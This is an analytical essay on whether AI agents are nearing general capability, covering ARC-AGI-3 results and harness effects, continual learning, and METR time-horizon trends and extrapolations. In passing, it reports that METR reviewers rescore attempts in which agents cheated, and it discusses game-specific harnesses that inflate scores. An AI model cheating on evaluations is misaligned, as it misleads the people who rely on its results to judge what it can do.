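When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, because ARC Prize at first used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten human players.

Alberto lists the scores that followed: 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same private games.

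ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that favours no company. It carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features for managing long records.

OpenAI had explained in July that its models write private reasoning before each reply, and that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 pictures at most.

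OpenAI ran the test again with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises an overlong record instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as much text. With Astra, the gap between the harnesses was even larger:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
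|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. At the "none" setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. TNW also corrects its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses.

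Some harnesses amount to cheating because they contain strategies that people worked out for particular games. Researchers at Duke University used a few public games to build one around Claude Opus 4.6. The model's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but its score on another game stayed at 0% because the strategies didn't carry over. Near-perfect scores from developers of agent software are also hard to interpret, because anyone can study the public games in advance. Strands Agents, for example, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. ARC Prize warns against treating self-reported scores as progress toward AGI.

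Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they contain nothing about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all of a provider's customers and weren't developed for this benchmark. He acknowledges that this makes comparisons between companies less even, but thinks it is acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly.

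The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The 99.9% is more relevant to judging how close a general agent is, because a working agent includes its harness and an employer would have no reason to switch off its memory.

### How much did Astra learn?

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected a gap in efficiency between people and AI systems to remain even after the systems could finish the games.

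Astra's notes suggest how it does this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps of its plan remained. One entry listed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. When another harness let Astra run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

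It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for caution from two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. Developers can generate millions of puzzles in the same style and train a model on successful solutions, until almost any new puzzle resembles one it has seen. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's own code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it.

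Anthropic finished Opus 5, and OpenAI finished Astra, after the format of the new games had become public. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

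ARC Prize designed its private games to differ from the public ones, so developers could not have trained on the private games without a leak. Practice on similar games may still have taught the models useful habits, such as trying each key once. People who have played a lot of video games also bring such habits to the test.

The more important limit is that the games' rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each game has a definite end. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Outside the games, a librarian may give the agent wrong information or change her mind, and the agent may not learn for weeks whether its plan worked.

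Learning was also expensive. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with a fee of about $13 for each game a human tester tried. This cost matters for how widely such a system could be used, but much less for whether anyone can build one.

### Why a deployed model stops learning

None of this requires that playing the other fifty-four games made Astra better at the fifty-fifth. What it learned about each game was in its record of that game, and its weights did not change during the test.

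Developers train a model and then release it, at which point it stops learning. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes this as a fundamental difference from people. Continual learning would remove the boundary between training and use.

Using a network and training it are different computations. To produce a token, a computer runs the input through the network without changing the weights. To train the network, the computer must also measure an error, calculate how each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights. Developers can do this after release, but they have good reasons not to do it after every conversation. Many customers share the same weights, so something the model learned from one company's files might appear in an answer to another. A malicious user could teach the model something harmful. Safety tests also apply only to the version examined,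 so if the model changed every hour, customers would soon be using a version that nobody had tested.

There is also a technical problem called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older skills. Suppose a tiny model estimates how many hours it takes to clear a room:

hours = w₁ + w₂ × s

Here s is 1 if the room is upstairs and 0 if it isn't. Both weights start at 1, so the model correctly predicts two hours for an upstairs room. It then learns from a ground-floor room that took 1.5 hours. Since s is 0 for that room, training changes only w₁, which rises to 1.5. The model is now right about the ground floor, but it predicts 2.5 hours for upstairs rooms, which it used to get right.

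The model could fit both facts with w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. It forgot the old answer because training on the new example did not penalize getting the old one wrong. In a large network, most weights contribute to many skills, so learning something new can cause forgetting on a much larger scale.

The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which works in the toy model. Developers can also limit how much important weights change, or put new skills in a small set of additional weights. But mixing in old examples requires keeping the old data and training on it again, and the other two methods limit how much the model can learn.

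### Four substitutes for lasting learning

The simplest substitute is **long context**, in which the harness keeps a full record of events in the model's input. The model can then reinterpret earlier details when it learns something new. This works well while the record fits, although each step becomes more expensive long before the limit, and OpenAI notes that a fuller input can slightly impair performance. Forty-odd pictures of a simple grid filled the space in the official harness, and a four-month project would produce far more material.

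**Written notes** keep the conclusions and drop the rest. They can last indefinitely and people can read them, but they may be wrong, and an agent that trusts a wrong note may never gather the evidence that would correct it. To address this, Karten's *Continual Harness* attaches a confidence level to every note, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent has repeatedly confirmed. A separate process revises the agent's set-up at regular intervals and whenever the agent loses a game or completes a level. Karten compared this design with another harness, Hermes, on the 25 public games, using the same Gemini model in both and a single run of each game.

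One model can also learn from another's notes. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, describes an experiment in which an agent based on GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games. A Gemini 3.7 Flash agent that learned from GPT-5.6's manuals then scored 96.42%, without any change to its model's weights. But Bedi's company makes agent software, and the manuals covered the same games that the Gemini agent went on to play. The result therefore doesn't show how well the agent would do on a game for which it had no manual.

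**Retrieval** is used when a collection of notes is too large for the model to read at every step. The harness stores the notes, searches for those that seem relevant to the current situation, and adds them to the model's input. It usually searches by comparing the meaning of the current text with that of each note. This works well for facts that someone might look up, but less well when the relevant lesson doesn't resemble the situation. For example, an agent booking a van for Thursday might need a note about a school concert, because the concert closes the only road wide enough for the van, but the note may not mention vans or Thursday. A person who got stuck in the traffic last time might remember the concert without searching.

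**Further training** changes the weights, so it can improve skills that are hard to put into words. Gato needed it to stack blue blocks on green ones. Competitors on ARC Prize's earlier puzzles used a quicker version called test-time training, which briefly trains a program on the few examples in a puzzle before it answers. This technique helped raise the best competition score on the first set of puzzles to 53.5% in 2024. In 2025, a team from Nvidia won the contest on the harder second set with a score of 24%, using a small model of four billion weights, synthetic puzzles and test-time training.

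Further training can make an agent forget things it learned earlier, and it needs a signal that shows what to reinforce. If the agent learns only whether the whole library move succeeded, it gets at most one bit of information from four months of work, and no indication of which decisions mattered. A written review of what went wrong could teach it much more, if the agent diagnoses the causes correctly.

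A program can also discard the weight changes from test-time training after each puzzle, so that nothing from the training lasts. Bedi's manuals lasted even though no weights were changed.

### The case that the gap rules out general agents soon

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and science, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2025. He had tried using language models in his own work and found that they did many tasks fairly well but, unlike an employee, never improved with feedback. He argued that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

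Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further when Patel interviewed him that September. In his view, language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world against which to judge outcomes, so they can't learn from the consequences of their actions. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to replace them.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that current methods need too much experience. AlphaStar practised against itself for 60,000 years, in addition to learning from human games that would take about 18.5 years to play. Someone who played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, and AlphaStar's practice against itself was about 2,600 times as much. Most jobs change faster than anyone could collect that much data about them. The essay concludes that AGI is very unlikely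 within five to ten years, and says that language models have made no progress on continual learning, data efficiency or generalisation.

A reader of Yarrow Bouchard's essay objected that OpenAI's o3 had matched people on ARC Prize's first set of puzzles, each of which gives only a few examples. Bouchard had been excited by that result at first, but less so after learning how much computing it took, including 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. The reader replied that o3 had compared its attempts and submitted one answer, rather than guessing until it was right, and that this would not have worked with a model that couldn't generalise at all.

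In the 2026 results, Astra needed fewer actions than most of the successful human players in games it hadn't seen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no progress" on generalisation or data efficiency. Astra is still far less efficient than a person if we count the enormous amount of training it needed first, but it can already be more efficient, at least in small games, if we count only what it needs in the new situation.

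The practice a system needs for each new job matters more to an employer than its initial training, which happens only once and benefits every copy of the model. Current agents don't need another 60,000 years of practice for each new game. If they needed that much for each new job, the argument from AlphaStar would still be decisive.

Bouchard has a better reply in the essay's discussion of benchmarks, that a system may pass a test but fail a slightly changed version of it. Image-recognition models correctly identified objects such as folding chairs 99.6% of the time in normal positions but only 67.1% of the time in unusual ones. Opus 5's results on The Witness lend this concern some support. *ARC-AGI-3* made the related claim in March 2026 that models reason well only where they have enough background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. Astra's success does little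 to refute this claim, because winning a game provides immediate, unambiguous feedback.

Sutton's objection applies more to models trained only to predict text than to current models, which developers also train by rewarding successful results. Within an episode, an agent with a harness does respond to the consequences of its actions. But he is right that those consequences don't improve the model's weights once it is in use.

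Patel's objection is the least weakened, because none of the experiments with games lasted long enough to test it. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to release something within a year that would count as progress on continual learning, and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. That range runs from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035, so most of it falls outside the five-year window. But he predicts gradual improvement, and a system could be useful in most jobs before it learns as well as a person.

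### Do the weights have to change?

In principle, a system can learn without changing its weights. A policy π(a | h) depends on the whole history h, so the same policy can produce different behaviour after every new experience. This is what happens when Astra works out a game. A system with frozen weights could in theory learn anything, provided it kept its full history and its weights were good enough to use it.

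In practice the harness has to shorten the history, so the agent acts on a summary. If two histories call for different actions but produce the same summary, no policy that relies on it can get both right. For example, the lift at the library might stick only when someone loads it from the left, and a note that reads "lift unreliable" leaves out that detail. So whether notes are enough depends on whether the agent can predict which details it will need.

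An agent can often learn facts, plans and explicit rules from written notes. Human organisations use files, manuals and checklists in the same way, and an agent can read them faster and more often than any employee. Skills such as fast packing are harder to write down. A model may already have the skill it needs from its original training. If it doesn't, a written description is unlikely to supply it, and the model's weights probably need to change.

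Those changes needn't happen continuously. A developer could collect a month of an agent's work, mix it with older data to limit forgetting, train a new version and test it before release. The agent would learn more slowly than a person who improves overnight, though one agent's experience could benefit every copy. This approach would suit a long-term job better than a single four-month project, where the agent needs most of its lessons before the next version is ready.

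Lasting weight changes are one way for a system to learn what an unfamiliar situation requires, and probably the only good way for some skills. Their absence doesn't rule out a general agent by the end of 2031, because notes already help with this and periodic training can help further. Sceptics would have a stronger case if agents with good notes stopped improving after a few weeks in an unfamiliar job while human recruits kept getting better. An employer could test this by giving both the same job for six months and comparing their work on similar tasks in the first and last months. Repeating the agent's last month without its notes would show how much of any improvement came from them.

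## How long can current systems stay on a task without help?

A six-month trial of an AI agent against a human recruit would be slow and expensive. METR uses a cheaper measure called the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, which is a much stronger claim than METR makes.

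### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests AI agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It also pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

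METR defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. People could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* on a personal blog. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it estimates the length.

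METR then puts a language model in a harness and gives it six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent cheated and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has h = 2 hours and β = 1. It should complete half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

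A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times know little about a task beforehand, much like a new contractor, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of that employee's day.

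METR is interested in work whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a system where each fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

### From seconds to a working day

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The table gives 50% horizons on both sets.

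| Model | Released | Older tasks | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

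The choice of tasks greatly affects the measured horizon. GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half when METR changed the tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the newer figures in the table for models up to Opus 4.5 predate it. At the recent pace of growth, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

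Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend mostly on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. With the newer tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are close to four months.

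Part of the early growth in time horizons may have required less improvement than it seems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. A system could therefore get from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to five hours.

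This makes the progress after GPT-4 less impressive, because GPT-4's horizon was at the easy end of that range. But it doesn't explain the speed of later progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already over 30 minutes, and about a year later Opus 4.6's was roughly 12 times as long.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. When the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this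 without more data from METR.

### Beyond 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. When an agent completes nearly every task, there are few failures to use in estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Mythos Preview's true horizon could be 16 hours or much longer. METR also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but did not consider them robust.

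METR updated its tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the new set includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

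The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, suggests a similar pace. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a rise of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had tested. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two estimates of the index's recent growth, 14 points a year from Epoch and 16.4 from OpenAI. At either rate, the horizon would double about every four months, provided the relation still holds for newer models.

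Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam, who reports this estimate, thinks such extrapolations badly overstate what agents can do in real work.

### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why longer tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays:

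P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t/h = −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon for every agent, however capable.

Ord's model fits the idea that one failed step is enough to ruin a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly says that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills each step requires. However, the measured ratios are lower than the model implies.

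| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 min | about 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 3.1 h | at most 0.19 |

Every row except the last uses METR's older tasks. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 is in the notes to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's designers. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview closer to four hours, which would raise its ratio to at most 0.25, still below 0.32.

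A low ratio means the agent fails more of the short tasks than Ord's model predicts but completes more of the very long ones. This happens when some tasks suit an agent much better than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, and Ord's model holds exactly within each half. Over all the tasks together, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

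In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Running an agent several times helps less when its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts at a task would succeed 97% of the time. If the agent always fails a third of tasks, always completes a third and has an even chance on each attempt at the rest, five attempts would complete only 66% of tasks on average, and more attempts could never raise that above 67%. An employer would do better to find out which tasks the agent can't do and give them to someone else, but a general agent should have few such tasks.

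The ratio of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon stood out when METR published it. Its 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, while its 80% horizon was about two minutes longer. *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion that puts recent growth at about ten times a year, calls this divergence weird because the two horizons had historically moved together. One suggestion there is that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

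The later result for Mythos Preview makes a lasting divergence between the 50% and 80% horizons look less likely, since its 80% horizon was several times longer. METR says the trends in the two horizons are very similar. Even so, the 50% horizon alone is not a safe guide to an agent's reliability.

### What another nine costs

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each further "nine" of reliability takes as much work as the last, so going from 99% success to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. People usually cite this as a reason for caution, because an impressive demonstration may work only 90% of the time.

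In Ord's model, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task of fixed length must cut its rate of fatal mistakes by a factor of about 10.5 to succeed 99% of the time. Its time horizon must grow by the same factor, which takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about two years if it doubles every seven. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes almost exactly as long.

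Karpathy's rule doesn't conflict with METR's trend. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work and developers work at a steady rate, the length of the tasks a system can complete grows exponentially. People who accept both the rule and the trend can still disagree about how many nines a general agent needs.

Many jobs need a success rate far above 50%. The next table compares Ord's model with a METR-style curve. Both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the METR-style curve is also set to an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

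| Success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

The 99% row is only a rough guide. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But a system that can often do two days' work might still manage only a few minutes' work at a reliability an accountant would accept.

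### Extrapolating to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year. Reaching 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000/16), or about 7.0 doublings, from 16 hours and about 9.3 from 3.1 hours. The table starts from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart. It also includes a working month of 167 hours, because sustained agency requires only weeks of independent work.

| Target | Four-month doublings | Seven-month doublings |
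|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month at 80% | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One year at 50% | September 2028 | mid-2030 |
| One year at 80% | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| One year at 99% | April 2031 | end of 2034 |

If the 89-day doubling time continued, the 50% horizon would reach a year in January 2028. The projected dates for the 50% and 80% horizons depend on the assumptions behind them, but all fall before the end of 2031, the latest by only about ten weeks. If doublings took longer than 7.3 months, the 80% horizon would not reach a year by then.

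The starting values are probably good enough. If all the horizons were too long by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the dates would be about five months later with four-month doublings and eight months later with seven-month doublings. That would move the October 2031 date into 2032 but leave the other dates for 50% and 80% inside the window.

It is less certain that the doubling time will stay the same. Horizons have grown exponentially for seven years, and METR saw no sign of a slowdown in the data up to Mythos Preview. They could even speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Since October 2025, scores on the company's capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic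 using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If spending is responsible, the pace of progress depends on whether companies can keep increasing it.

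The calculation also treats a 2,000-hour project as a longer version of a 16-hour one. METR's human testers had at most eight hours for a task, so nobody has timed people for this purpose on anything close to a year's work. Most jobs consist of many shorter tasks, and an agent that did each one well might not need a 2,000-hour horizon. But METR's times are for people who are new to a task, unlike an employee eleven months into a job. An agent without lasting learning keeps starting afresh, so it could fall behind such an employee even if it never failed a task like METR's.

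The weakest assumption is that software tasks represent other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) estimates horizons in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's ordinary interface. METR found similar exponential trends but very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

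For a general agent, the fields where AI is furthest behind matter most. If AI's horizon in one necessary field were 100 times shorter than in software, that field would need 6.6 more doublings than software to reach the same level. AI would then be able to do a year's work in that field with 80% success in September 2031 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in 2035 if it doubled every seven.

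METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they succeeded much less often when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Horizons inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have published records of how often agents succeed at research tasks that their own staff assign. Naam uses these records to calculate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates for current models that extrapolate from METR's tests are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Five or six doublings could close these gaps, but Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than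 METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's results for longer tasks look better. iXBT reports that from March to the autumn, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to the midpoints of these ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the autumn. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to METR's trend, though a curve through two points is only a rough estimate.

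Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's agents may be getting better at long tasks they used to fail while still failing many short ones. A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon means this. Rare failures on short tasks would then be the main obstacle to unsupervised work. The 80% horizon was 16 minutes in October 2026 and would have to double at least once every 4.9 months to reach 2,000 hours by the end of 2031.

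OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. If researchers now give agents harder work of the same estimated length, the records understate progress. The people who estimate task lengths also know the code well, so a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take one of METR's testers much longer. Naam cites an estimate that this difference can be up to tenfold, which would account for much of the gap but not all of it.

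The company records are closer to real employment than METR's tests, though they cover only AI research. They make the table's dates for 80% look optimistic, but cast less doubt on its dates for 50%.

### Will long tasks teach a general skill?

Whether the trend can continue depends partly on what models learn when developers train them on long tasks. Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, debated this in March 2025. They agreed that the key ability is staying on course through a long project in any field, but disagreed about whether language models were acquiring it.

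Ruthenis had expected models trained to reason step by step to discover a compact general method of reasoning that would let them think productively for as long as a problem required. He thought they had instead learned to reason productively only up to a fixed limit, which developers could raise only by training a larger successor. He expected the same of agents. Each generation would manage slightly longer tasks but need much more computing power than the last, and agents would work reliably in the environments they had trained in but fail outside them.

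Kokotajlo thought models had been improving at long tasks for several years. He expected developers to train them in many more kinds of environment, and thought the variety would teach them skills that carry over to new work, such as checking progress and recovering from mistakes.

Horizons have since grown faster than Ruthenis's description suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before the exchange, had a horizon of about an hour, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours a year later. But exponential growth alone doesn't refute his view, which allows horizons to keep growing for as long as developers can pay for more computing. Companies were also spending much more on computing during this period.

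*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* offers some evidence about what the extra training taught. It attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is the sort of skill Kokotajlo expected to transfer. The attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence of transfer, because developers can easily train and score agents in cybersecurity.

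GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is the best evidence so far for transfer, though developers may have trained it on similar games. METR's November results support Ruthenis's view. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train models for either task, because no program can check the answers.

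OpenAI's records don't fully support either view. Its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring the training of models but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run them, even though code is easier to check than most work. In the same records, the median researcher's spending on agents rose from $1,500 a day in September to about $2,400 in October. Ruthenis predicted rising costs, but this increase doesn't show that a task of a given length had become more expensive, because researchers were also running many more agents at once.

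A fairer test would compare the additional computing needed for each doubling of the horizon. If that amount keeps growing steeply, Ruthenis is right about the computing required, even if the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. The shape of the success curve could also help. An agent with a general ability to stay on course should succeed almost as often on a 160-hour task as on a 16-hour one, so its curve would flatten at the long end. If the curve only moves to the right with each new model, agents still have a fixed limit on how long a task they can handle. The measured ratios have fallen and probably risen again, and they also depend on the tasks used, so they don't yet favour either view.

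In a related debate in 2025, one sceptic said he would change his mind about short timelines if horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview passed that mark on METR's tasks within a year. Agents have not passed it on OpenAI's and Google's own work, according to the companies' records, so he could still reasonably say METR's tasks weren't realistic enough.

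## How well do current agents cope across different kinds of work?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a computer can score. A general agent would also have to draw floor plans, price products and decide whether a research idea is worth another week of work. Tests of such work usually need human judges, which makes them slow and expensive, and their results vary widely. AI agents now often match professionals at producing office documents, but the best agent tested on a broad set of freelance projects fails about five out of six.

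### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can do jobs that freelancers have already done. It uses 240 projects, most of which the researchers bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, product designs, architectural drawings, sound editing and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours because some took more than 100.

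Three people compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In the first round, the judges agreed 94% of the time, but it is easy for judges to agree when almost all the work fails. The freelancer's work is the human baseline, but a second competent freelancer would probably not score 100%, since judges would rate some of her work below the original.

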